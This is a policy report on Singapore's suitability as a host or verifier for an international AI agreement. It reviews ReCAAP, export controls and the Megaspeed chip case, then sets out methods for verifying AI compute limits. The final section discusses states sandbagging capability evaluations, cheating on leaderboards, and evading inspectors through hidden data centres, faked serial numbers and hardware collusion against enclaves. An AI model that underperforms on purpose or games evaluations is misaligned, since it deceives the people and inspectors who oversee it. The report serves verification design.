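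### The Shangri-La Dialogue

The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, chose Singapore for its Asian defence conference in 2002 and has held it there nearly every year since. The conference is called the Shangri-La Dialogue, after the hotel where it meets. The institute sets the programme and invites the speakers, while the Singapore government supports the event, protects the delegates and uses it for its own diplomacy. Ministers give speeches and can meet rivals privately without the ceremony of a state visit.

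Invited governments can also refuse to meet each other or to attend. At the Shangri-La Dialogue in 2023, China's defence minister shook hands with his American counterpart at dinner but declined a formal meeting, and in 2025 China didn't send its minister at all. Singapore can do little about this. A conference can survive a year without an important guest, but an inspection regime would be in serious trouble if the country due for inspection could refuse to take part.

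### INTERPOL and APEC

INTERPOL, the international police organisation, opened its Global Complex for Innovation in Singapore in 2015. Singapore provided the building, where INTERPOL staff work on cybercrime, police training and new technology. INTERPOL's headquarters stayed in Lyon, as did the commission that hears complaints when, for example, a government uses INTERPOL's wanted notices to pursue a political opponent. That commission is the part of INTERPOL most like a verifier, because it can rule against a member state.

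APEC's members decided in 1992 to put their secretariat in Singapore. The United States, China and Taiwan are all members, so the secretariat's staff have worked for decades with governments that disagree even about whether Taiwan is a country. The staff prepare meetings and manage projects, but they don't punish members that ignore APEC's commitments, which are voluntary.

### How the piracy centre collects reports

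The closest thing to a verification body in Singapore is the Information Sharing Centre of ReCAAP, an agreement against piracy and armed robbery of ships in Asia. It collects reports from governments, classifies them and publishes the results. Japan's prime minister, Junichiro Koizumi, proposed the agreement in 2001, according to a Singapore government paper, *Factsheet on the Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery*. Singapore paid the centre's entire start-up cost, about S$2.2 million. The centre's *About ReCAAP Information Sharing Centre* lists 21 member states, including China and the United States.

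Each member names a *focal point*, usually a coastguard or maritime authority, to deal with the centre. An attack on the bulk carrier Power Globe, which ReCAAP ISC's *Annual Report 2025* describes, shows how a report gets there:

1. At 3:40 a.m. on 16 October 2025, the crew found two men with knives in the steering gear room. The ship was about seven nautical miles off Pulau Cula, an Indonesian island. The men fled, and the captain reported the incident to Singapore's vessel traffic service.
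2. Singapore warned other ships, alerted its navy and coastguard police, and passed the information to Indonesia.
3. The police boarded the ship and searched it. Some engine parts were missing.
4. Singapore's focal point, the Maritime and Port Authority, sent a report to the centre.
5. The centre classified the incident by severity and published it. Knives without injuries would normally put it in the second-lowest of four categories.

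The focal points do most of the checking. They must verify the details before submitting a report, and in 2025 they reported 98% of the 132 incidents on record, according to the centre's own account of that year (ReCAAP ISC). The centre's staff analyse what governments send them and do not investigate each robbery themselves. Between 2007 and 2025, about 40% of reports arrived more than five days after the incident.

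### What happens when a report is disputed

The centre has no power to overrule a government. It cannot release a member's information without that member's prior consent under the treaty (Centre for International Law, *Regional Cooperation Agreement on Combating Piracy and Armed Robbery against Ships*, 2004). Its governing council decides by consensus, so any member can block a change of policy. Members must settle disputes about the agreement by negotiation. The treaty doesn't let one member's police operate in another's territory, and it has no effect on territorial disputes.

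These rules make ReCAAP safe to join, though they would severely weaken an arms inspectorate. A government that reports a robbery gives up very little control over what happens next, and China can take part alongside neighbours whose maritime claims it rejects.

The best-known argument over the ReCAAP centre's figures was about how to count incidents. In 2015, media reports, apparently prompted by parts of the shipping industry, accused the centre of playing down piracy, and its director replied in an open letter. RSIS's *Piracy Monitoring Wars* (2015), by the former Australian naval officer Sam Bateman, traces the quarrel partly to a rival reporting centre in Kuala Lumpur, funded by shipping and insurance interests. That centre counted a petty theft in port the same as a hijacking, while ReCAAP graded incidents by violence and economic loss.

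Grading incidents by severity can give a very different picture from counting them. The number of incidents in Asia rose by 23% in 2025, but in 67 of the 127 completed attacks the robbers were unarmed and hurt nobody, and none of the 127 fell into the most serious category. Bateman thought ReCAAP's grading gave the truer picture. Still, ReCAAP is run by governments, which have some reason to make their waters look safe, just as insurers have some reason to make them look dangerous. Singapore's prime minister has proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, which would also need a severity scale and would probably meet the same suspicion.

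### The neighbours that stayed out

Indonesia and Malaysia, Singapore's neighbours on the Straits of Malacca and Singapore, have never joined ReCAAP. In The Borneo Post's *Call on M'sia to join regional maritime movement against piracy* (2015), a Malaysian shipping official, Renco Yong, blamed a disagreement over putting the headquarters in Singapore. Malaysia already had the rival centre in its capital, and Indonesia was also worried about its sovereignty. The two governments closest to the problem were therefore unwilling to accept Singapore even as the host of an office that shares information about piracy.

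Their absence matters because 108 of the 132 incidents in 2025 happened in the straits, most of them near Indonesian islands. Singapore's focal point submitted 83 of the 88 reports that reached the centre within a day. An Indonesian official could fairly complain that the host country supplies much of the published record of crime off Indonesia's coast.

Both countries cooperate anyway. Their officers attend the centre's workshops, and Indonesia receives information about robberies near its islands. The three coastal states also run a separate forum on navigation and the environment in the straits. The forum met in August, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore reaffirm commitment on Straits of Malacca and Singapore* (2026).

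But sharing information is not enough to catch robbers. In November 2025, about 45 people in 11 small boats stripped scrap metal from a barge off the Indonesian coast for roughly an hour while its crew kept Singapore informed. They fled only after the barge turned towards Singapore and a police vessel approached. A series of arrests by Indonesia in July and August 2025 probably did the most to reduce the thefts. The straits had 94 incidents in the first seven months of that year and 14 in the last five. The improvement has lasted, with 50 incidents across Asia in the first nine months of 2026, down from 120 in the same period of 2025 (Lianhe Zaobao's *今年首九个月亚洲海盗及武装抢劫船只事故锐减58%* (2026)).

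An AI agreement could not work around non-members as easily as ReCAAP does. ReCAAP can report on robberies near Indonesia, which is not a member, because ships' crews see them and call Singapore. A forbidden training run in a Chinese or American data centre might not be visible from outside.

### Who pays, and who is in charge

Singapore gave ReCAAP about S$2.17 million in the 2025 financial year, three-quarters of all members' voluntary contributions. China gave about S$66,000, and the centre lists no payment from the United States. This keeps the organisation cheap for the other members. But if a treaty verifier depended this much on one country, any state it accused could question its independence.

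Singapore has limited this problem by keeping its government separate from the centre, which is an international organisation with legal immunities. RSIS (2008) describes its staff as a mix of locals and officers on loan from member states. The centre's present director came from the Indian Coast Guard, and the chair of its governing council is Filipino.

China seems comfortable with the arrangement. In a message that ReCAAP ISC published for the agreement's twentieth anniversary in 2026, China's former representative on the council praised the agreement as a successful model of cooperation between governments. This is some evidence of China's support, but China has never had to accept a ruling against itself there, because the agreement targets robbers, whom every member wants to stop, and not the members themselves.

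### Can a good host also judge?

A verifier needs both sides' trust for years, even when it finds against one of them, whereas a summit host needs their consent for only a few days. Kim Jong Un could have left the June 2018 summit in Singapore at any point without admitting to anything. A state that expels inspectors after a bad report, by contrast, looks guilty, so before it signs it will want to know how the inspectors reach their conclusions and who can correct them.

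A good host is also discreet, whereas a verifier sometimes has to announce that a friend is cheating, with enough evidence to convince other governments. After the 2015 meeting, Singapore's foreign ministry praised the dialogue and called Singapore a friend of both sides, as the occasion required. Such meetings have given Singapore plenty of practice at being discreet but no experience of publicly accusing another government.

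Some of Singapore's experience as a host would apply to an international AI regime. A laboratory that tests secret AI models needs guards, reliable officials and a government that keeps confidences, and Singapore has provided these for guests who distrusted each other. Its experience would be most useful if another body made the judgments. Austria hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, but the agency's own inspectors decide whether a country's nuclear declarations are correct. Singapore could offer an AI inspectorate premises, immunities and money, as it did for ReCAAP.

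Even Singapore's offer to host may attract less interest than it hopes. Trump and Xi held their 2026 meetings in China and the United States rather than in a neutral country. A permanent inspectorate would need a headquarters, but Vienna and Geneva have hosted such organisations for much longer.

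## How has Singapore kept its arms control and export control commitments?

Other countries would probably look at how well Singapore keeps its own agreements before letting it check whether they keep theirs. Singapore has joined the main treaties against nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and has passed laws to carry them out. Its record on goods that only pass through the country is more contested. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences for advanced AI chips sent to Singapore because it feared that some would end up in China.

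### Treaty memberships

The dates below come from four records: a matrix by the 1540 Committee, the treaty database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), *Republic of Singapore* by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and AMP EID, a database of health and biosecurity policies. The 1540 Committee is the UN Security Council body that tracks national laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

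| Agreement | What it does | Singapore's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Bans biological weapons, but has no inspectors | Signed 19 June 1972, ratified 2 December 1975 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Bars members without nuclear weapons from getting them | Ratified 10 March 1976 |
| IAEA safeguards agreement | Lets the agency check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use | In force 18 October 1977 |
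| Southeast Asian nuclear-weapon-free zone | Keeps nuclear weapons out of the region | Ratified 27 March 1997 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections | Signed 14 January 1993, ratified 21 May 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | Bans nuclear test explosions, but is not yet in force | Ratified 10 November 2001 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | Gives the agency more information and access | Signed 22 September 2005, in force 31 March 2008 |

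Singapore still keeps these memberships up to date. In September 2025 it accepted an addendum to the regional treaty, four months after the addendum was adopted. Goh (2025) notified Thailand of the acceptance in *Deposition of Singapore's Instrument of Acceptance to the Addendum*.

The 1540 Committee warns that its matrix is not a tool for measuring compliance. A state can join every treaty and pass every law but still not enforce them.

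Singapore has kept its nuclear commitments easily. It has no nuclear facilities and no stocks of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks countries' nuclear policies. With so little to inspect, the IAEA does much less routine checking there than in a country with reactors.

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires more work because Singapore has a large chemical industry. Singapore Customs is the national authority for the convention, and a Singaporean laboratory analyses samples for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Companies need licences to handle the most sensitive chemicals, and international inspectors can visit ordinary commercial plants. So parts of the government are used to letting foreign inspectors examine private businesses, which an AI agreement might also require.

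### Why Singapore stayed out of the nuclear ban treaty

Singapore is the only member of ASEAN that has not signed the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. It voted to start the negotiations and took part in them, but was the only country to abstain when 122 others voted to adopt the text. It has abstained on every annual UN resolution about the treaty since, including in 2025, and has attended all three meetings of the treaty's members as an observer.

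The government's stated reason is that the negotiators did not fully address its concerns. It insists that the new treaty must not affect countries' rights and obligations under other agreements. According to the Ban Monitor, Singapore's conduct is compatible with every prohibition in the treaty, so it could join without changing what it does.

None of the nuclear powers has joined the ban treaty, and Singapore seems to prefer agreements that those powers might accept. The test-ban treaty cannot take effect until more states ratify it, including the United States and China. At a 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor urged those states to do so (*Statement by Ambassador Burhan Gafoor*, 2026). Singapore also supports a new treaty against producing nuclear material for weapons, provided that it is "effectively verifiable".

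### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Singapore has been less cautious about the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI), which the United States leads and China rejects. President George W. Bush launched it in 2003 to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related parts. The PSI is a set of shared principles, with no treaty, headquarters or inspectors. Participants say they will share intelligence, search suspect ships under their own flags or in their own ports, and seize illegal cargo where their laws allow it.

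*Disarmament*, from Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) among the initiatives Singapore participates in. Singapore hosted the first PSI exercise in Southeast Asia, Deep Sabre, in August 2005, and held further exercises under that name in 2009 and 2016. In the 2005 exercise, teams from several countries practised boarding a suspect ship at sea and searching its cargo in port. The port search matters more for Singapore, because a navy rarely has legal grounds to stop a foreign ship on the open ocean, but customs officers can search one that docks.

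China has declined to join the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI). Its government says it shares the aim of stopping the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but objects that participants might intercept ships in violation of international law. Defenders of the PSI reply that its principles commit states to act only within national and international law. China's worry is still understandable, because the United States has the largest say in which shipments count as suspicious, and a state whose ship is stopped has no PSI body to appeal to.

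Singapore's participation shows that it will sometimes join an American security project over Chinese objections. It is weaker evidence about how Singapore enforces the rules, because in an exercise the ship's crew cooperates, the cargo is known and the outcome is agreed in advance.

### How the law treats a shipment in transit

The main law governing shipments is the *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002*, in force since 1 January 2003. *Strategic goods* are military equipment and "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and weapons uses. Singapore takes its list of these goods from the groups of supplier countries that coordinate export controls (Feroz, 2025, *Updates to Singapore's Strategic Trade Controls*). The 2025 list has 149 category codes.

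Suppose a ship carrying carbon fibre stops in Singapore on its way from Europe to the Middle East. The fibre could go into bicycles or into centrifuges that enrich uranium. Cargo that stays on the same ship is *in transit*, and moving it to another ship is *transhipment*.

An exporter in Singapore needs a permit for anything on the full list. For goods passing through, the rules are lighter:

1. The trader needs a permit if the goods are on a separate transit or transhipment list. In 2019 Singapore added 37 product categories to each, according to Singapore Customs' *Singapore's Strategic Trade Control Regime Updates* (2020).
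2. Other strategic goods need a permit only if they stay in the free trade zone for more than 45 days by sea or 21 days by air.
3. A "catch-all" rule covers any goods at all, listed or not, if the trader knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will use them for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that carry them. Customs can also trigger this rule by notifying the trader.

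A trader must apply for a permit at least five working days before the ship arrives. Singapore Customs' *Individual Permit* lists the supporting documents, including the export licence from the country of origin, a statement from the end user, contracts and invoices. Moving the goods without a required permit is a crime.

The system relies heavily on what traders declare. A smuggler who describes the fibre as bicycle parts and gives a false buyer would not apply for a permit, and Customs cannot open every container in one of the world's busiest ports. In a circular, Singapore Customs (2025) told traders to describe their goods more fully so that it would have "better visibility" of cargo moving through the country. Fuller descriptions help Customs choose which containers to open, but they do little to expose a carefully prepared false declaration.

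The rules on North Korea are simpler. Since 8 November 2017, Singapore has banned all commercial trade with the country, including goods in transit, so officers don't have to decide whether a particular machine could help build a missile.

Enforcement proved harder in an older case. Singapore prosecuted one of its own companies, but its sanctions rules were too narrow to support the main charge. In 2013 Panama stopped a North Korean ship, the Chong Chon Gang, and found Cuban weapons hidden under sugar. Chinpo Shipping, a Singapore company, had paid about US$72,000 for the ship's passage through the Panama Canal. A court convicted Chinpo in 2015 of breaking Singapore's sanctions rules. The High Court overturned that conviction in 2017 because prosecutors had not proved that the payment could have contributed to North Korea's nuclear or missile programmes. Chinpo's other conviction, for sending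 money abroad without a licence, stood.

### The Megaspeed investigation

AI chips have tested Singapore's commitments more publicly. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and smugglers can evade these restrictions by selling the chips to a third country first.

In February 2025 an anonymous tip-off led the Singapore police to servers that might contain Nvidia chips. American suppliers had sold the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The police suspected that someone had lied about where the servers would end up. In the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025), the minister said no foreign government had asked for the investigation.

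Police and customs officers raided 22 locations on 26 February and arrested nine people (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). Three men were charged the next day. Prosecutors accuse two of them of falsely assuring the server maker Supermicro that the servers would go only to authorised users (Chua, *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers*, 2025). The case involves transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

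The same investigation covered Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres across Southeast Asia. Megaspeed allegedly passed more than US$7.5 billion worth of chips to Chinese firms through its subsidiaries (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The company denies wrongdoing.

American officials had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June, according to The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* (2026). But Singapore learned of the American interest only on 24 June 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). That day the US Bureau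 of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, carried out a voluntary check at the company.

The Singapore police interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive, on the same day and took away Huang's passport. In July they asked the American authorities to help them get information from Supermicro, and repeated the request several times from September. The ministry says it has received little.

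In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role at Megaspeed. They gave her a stern warning, returned her passport and barred her from re-entering Singapore. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigation began. By July 2026 Singapore had charged four people and four companies in cases that include server fraud.

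A warning seems light for a false statement to the police in such a large case. The ministry says it has dealt with similar cases in the same way. The weak result over the declarations is easier to explain, because proving that someone lied about a server's destination requires prosecutors to show where it went, and most of that evidence was in Malaysia or with American companies. Shanmugam had said at the start that Singapore has "no visibility beyond our borders".

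Other governments could get evidence that Singapore could not. Indonesian officials raided the office of Megaspeed's local subsidiary as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested, and found server racks without their chips. This suggests that the chips were never installed there, but doesn't show where they were.

### The American rule of November 2026

Singapore has joined the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and it controls trade in military and dual-use goods through its Strategic Goods (Control) Act. Its control list follows those of the four main multilateral export control regimes, although it belongs to none of them. Singapore does not consider itself legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it has acted when suspected evasion may have broken its own laws. In February 2025, it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they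 had misled suppliers about the end users of servers that may have contained Nvidia chips.

Eight days later BIS announced a new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two changes that matter for Singapore.

Exporters now need an American licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Sales to companies headquartered in America are exempt if they meet certain conditions and the seller reports them. A Singaporean data centre operator may therefore have to wait for a licence when Amazon or Microsoft would not need one for their data centres in Singapore.

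The rule also restricts *remote access*, or using a chip over the internet without possessing it. According to BIS (2026), the aim is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Anyone who supplies chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide companies based in China with more computing power than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This threshold is low for a modern data centre. Centres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

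Before November, data centres in Southeast Asia could legally sell computing power to Chinese technology companies (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*). The new US rule claims that some of those arrangements were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster calls this contestable. Since even American companies could not be sure the business was forbidden, Singapore can hardly be blamed for failing to stop it.

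The Commerce Department said that Singapore and the other four countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Sales figures partly explain the suspicion. In 2025 Nvidia attributed 22% of its global revenue from chip sales to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were in use there, according to *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026). Most of the rest never entered Singapore, because companies buy chips through a Singapore office and have them delivered elsewhere. The gap isn't itself evidence of smuggling, but smuggled chips are harder to detect when so many legitimate orders are also billed to Singapore and delivered elsewhere.

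### Whose law does Singapore enforce?

Prime Minister Wong responded on 17 November by offering to facilitate American checks on how companies in Singapore use their chips. Wong also repeated that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls. The two positions fit together once one separates the laws involved:

| Situation | Whose rule applies | What Singapore does |
|---|---|---|
| A trader moves listed missile parts through the port without a permit | Singapore's, based on lists that many countries share | Stops the goods and can prosecute |
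| A company trades with North Korea | Singapore's, which also carries out UN sanctions | Stops the goods and can prosecute |
| A company lies in Singapore about where AI servers are going | Singapore's law on fraud | Can prosecute, with up to 20 years in prison |
| A company openly sends AI chips to a buyer that only American rules forbid | America's | Does not prosecute, but can help American officials to check |

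Singapore Customs' *Joint Advisory* (2025), issued in April on AI chips, told companies that the government does not condone using their association with Singapore to evade any trading partner's controls. This wording allows Singapore to treat American and Chinese rules alike. If Singapore enforced every trading partner's export rules, it would soon have to enforce some that contradicted each other.

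In practice, helping another country enforce its export controls can be hard to distinguish from enforcing them. On 23 November the United States moved to put Megaspeed and six related firms on its Entity List, which makes it very hard for them to buy American technology. The next day Wong said that Singapore was working on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement" (Wong Pei Ting, 2026, *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). A Chinese company that loses its supply after American inspectors visit a Singapore data centre may not care which government signed the order, and this could make Singapore look less neutral to Beijing.

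The checks may also reveal less than they seem to. The visit to Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary, and inspectors in Singapore could not count servers that had gone to Malaysia. Even if every chip is where it was declared to be, customers abroad may be using the chips over the internet. To detect this, inspectors would need to examine the data centre's customer records and find out who owns each customer, and shell companies make ownership easy to disguise.

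### Two American verdicts on the same record

On 1 December, Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary at the State Department, said the United States wanted Singapore to "shape the standard for trusted AI data centres" and was very impressed with its cooperation. Garekar (2026), in *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, notes that the Commerce Department had classified Singapore as a higher risk two weeks earlier.

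Helberg was trying to calm fears about chip supplies across the region, so some of his praise was diplomacy. But both verdicts can be true. Helberg was praising how Singapore responds when the United States raises a concern, while the Commerce Department was judging how likely chips are to be diverted, and a country that responds well can still be convenient for smugglers.

After 21 months of investigation, Singapore has announced no charge against Megaspeed, and tough action has come mostly from the United States. Singapore's best defence is that it began its own investigation before it knew of any American interest in the company, and that the United States then gave it little of the information it requested. On the evidence so far, Singapore has broken no export control commitment over the chips, because it never promised to enforce the American rules.

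If Singapore signed an AI agreement that limited chip sales, it would lose that defence, because the limits would become its own obligations. The government could add the chips to its strategic goods lists, as it does with missile parts, and Customs would then have clear authority to stop a shipment of servers in the port. Customs would still need information from Malaysia, Indonesia and the United States about where earlier shipments went.

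## How does verifying a treaty differ from testing a product?

A bank that pays for a test of its chatbot usually wants to know about the faults, while a state that has broken an agreement wants inspectors to miss the violation. The Megaspeed investigation was closer to treaty verification than AI Verify is, because the police had to consider that someone might be hiding chips from them.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, sets out an early proposal for checking rules on AI training. It assumes that the party under inspection may be willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply. That assumption changes almost every part of the job:

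| | Testing a bank's chatbot | Verifying a state's compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks for the check | The bank, or a customer it wants to win | The other parties to the agreement |
| What the tester examines | The system that the bank submits | Every chip, data centre and model that the agreement covers, declared or not |
| What the tested party wants | To find faults before customers do, or to get a good report | To appear compliant, whether or not it is |
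| Who controls access | The bank, which can end the contract | The agreement, ideally through rights that the state cannot withdraw |
| What counts as proof | Results above a threshold, often one the bank chose | Evidence that would convince a rival government |
| What follows a bad result | The bank fixes the chatbot, delays it or launches it anyway | More inspections, a dispute, sanctions or the end of the agreement |

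Proof is the hardest of these. A tester can prove that a chatbot leaks data by making it do so again, but a verifier has to show that nobody in an entire country did something the treaty bans. A bank can also decline a test without raising suspicion, whereas Shavit would treat a state's refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

Companies cheat on product tests too. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a leading developer that privately tried 27 versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the top score. But an inspectorate that misleads a state can do more harm than a misleading leaderboard, because the state may have given up its own AI project for nothing, while a customer can buy something else.

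### Checking a limit on training

An agreement might ban training a model with more than 10²⁵ operations (individual calculations) without approval. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses this kind of limit as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule.

Shavit's system for checking such a limit would work roughly like this:

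1. Governments track specialised AI chips from the factory, so that they know how many each state has.
2. Built-in software on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the part of the model it is training. It also saves a *hash* of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that different data would almost certainly not match.
3. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including its data and settings.
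4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and ask for the record behind each hash.
5. The two sides confirm, without exposing the developer's secrets, that the recorded training would have produced that snapshot.

Bigger training runs are easier to catch because they use more chips. If a state had 100,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's H100, inspectors would have to check about 770 of them a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. For the same chance of catching a smaller run, the size of the one used to train OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3, they would have to check about 24,000 a year.

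Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could police the higher limit worldwide, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The estimate assumed 10 million chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million, which would roughly double the work if the chips were equally fast.

A company can also deceive inspectors with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe an American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege a scheme in which real servers were shipped to China while inspectors were shown non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors, on arrival, check the company representatives'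 credentials against those submitted beforehand and confirm that the equipment runs.

Another approach is to monitor the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device that would hash all the data entering and leaving a data centre. The owner would keep the data, and inspectors could later pick hashes at random and have a secure facility check the data behind them. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one, regardless of the volume of traffic. Nobody has built the device yet, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could produce a demonstration version in a few months.

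### Twenty data centres and five visits

Suppose a state declares 20 data centres, and inspectors visit five at random and recognise any violation they see. If one site is breaking the rules, the inspectors have a 25% chance of visiting it. If two sites are, the chance of missing both is 15/20 × 14/19, or about 55%, so the inspectors find at least one about 45% of the time.

Four rounds of visits in a year would raise the chance of finding a single violating site to 68%, as long as the state could not predict the visits and move the work.

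Testing a submitted model would not reveal either site. Evaluators could learn a great deal about that model by asking it 30,000 questions, but the state would not submit a model it had trained illegally.

Now suppose the state does the forbidden training at a 21st data centre that it never declared. The inspectors could visit all 20 declared sites, find every one in order and still miss the violation.

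Finding a hidden site takes other methods, such as satellite images, electricity records, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100 chips, because the cooling equipment is unusual for a building of that size. In one published trial, a classifier found every data centre above that threshold and missed every smaller one. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a site with 1,000 chips can have the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. They also cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state works hard to conceal them.

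Whether these methods are good enough depends on where the agreement sets its limit on training compute. At full speed, about 320 H100s could perform 10²⁵ operations in a year, though real training runs are less efficient and might need two or three times as many. Even that many would be easy to hide. A run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 32,000 H100s for a year, which would probably be visible in satellite images unless the state disguised the site or split it up. The four proposed bans that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, so satellites would be of some use in verifying the highest limits but almost useless for the lowest.

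It may be easier to stop a state from filling a hidden site with chips in the first place. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory. That would not cover chips already sold, perhaps a million of which have no known owner.

Inspectors also need a right to visit places that merely look suspicious. A steady 10-megawatt load could come from an illegal data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a paper mill. If inspectors had no right to visit the site, they could only accuse the state or let the matter drop.

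### Checking deployment and capability

An agreement might allow states to deploy only models that have passed certain tests. Inspectors would then need proof that the model in use is the one that passed, which an AI Verify report cannot provide.

*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a prototype in which the auditor tests a model inside an *enclave*, a protected area of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. The enclave signs the result, which goes into a public register, and users can then check that the model answering them is the audited one. The prototype used Llama 3.1, a model that anyone can download. The method would work well for a public chatbot, but it would reveal nothing about a different model that an army runs privately.

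A limit on capability, such as a ban on models that can carry out serious cyberattacks, depends on dangerous-capability evaluations. A state under such a limit has an extra reason to deliberately make its model underperform in these tests. It could also submit a harmless version and make it more capable afterwards with further training. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that this training typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original run. A capability limit therefore needs checks on data centres as well as on models.

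### How can inspectors check secrets without learning them?

An inspector who can copy a model's weights could steal work worth billions of dollars, and one who examines a military data centre might learn what the military is planning. Inspectors also have to keep their test questions secret from the state they are inspecting, and a test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain dangerous knowledge.

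The Singapore AISI has helped to try out one solution. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced in August that it had tested a Google model without seeing the weights, while Google could not see the questions. The method has four main steps:

1. One side starts an enclave, in this case on an Nvidia H100 in Google's cloud.
2. The enclave produces a signed hash of the software it is running, and both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
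3. The developer sends in its model and the evaluator sends in its questions, both encrypted.
4. The enclave runs the test, sends the evaluator the results and shuts down.

Each side can also hide parts of its own program, as long as the enclave restricts those parts to ordinary calculations that cannot send data out.

An earlier trial by Britain's AI institute and Anthropic used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes PySyft, is also working with NIST, so Singapore is gaining experience with a tool that the American agency may use too.

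The pilot was still much easier than treaty verification. Google volunteered, the model was the relatively small Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and Singapore's questions were about harmful content in a local context, not weapons. The enclave could not show whether Google had other models elsewhere.

It also required trust in the hardware. Trask and colleagues explain that the cloud provider and the chipmaker could defeat the protection by working together. Google both provided the cloud and owned the model, so Singapore had to trust that the chipmakers would not help Google cheat. That trust is reasonable for a commercial test, but a Chinese ministry would hardly trust an American cloud and American chips with state secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) considers this kind of technology probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the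 United States or China.

For more sensitive secrets, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. A state would first hand over hashes of its work, which reveal nothing. Later it would bring the work itself to the site, where computers would confirm that it matched the hashes, check it against the rules and release only the verdict. Singapore could offer the land, electricity and guards, but both sides would have to inspect the hardware.

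### What works today

The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it could check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Declared chips and data centres | Works now, but takes a lot of labour |
| Satellite images | Undeclared data centres | Work now for large sites that nobody has disguised |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any kind of breach | Could start soon, but depend on someone coming forward |
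| Timing a chip's replies | Where the chip is | Could be ready in about a year |
| Enclaves | A secret model, using secret questions | Work for small commercial tests |
| Hashing a data centre's traffic | Whether the owner has declared all its work | Design only |
| Snapshots and training records | How a developer trained a model | Need more research |
| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How many operations each chip has performed | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 more to spread |

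The timing method relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a signal from a server in Singapore within a thousandth of a second, the chip can be at most 150 kilometres from the server. A chip in Beijing could pass this test only if someone near Singapore had the chip's secret key and answered for it.

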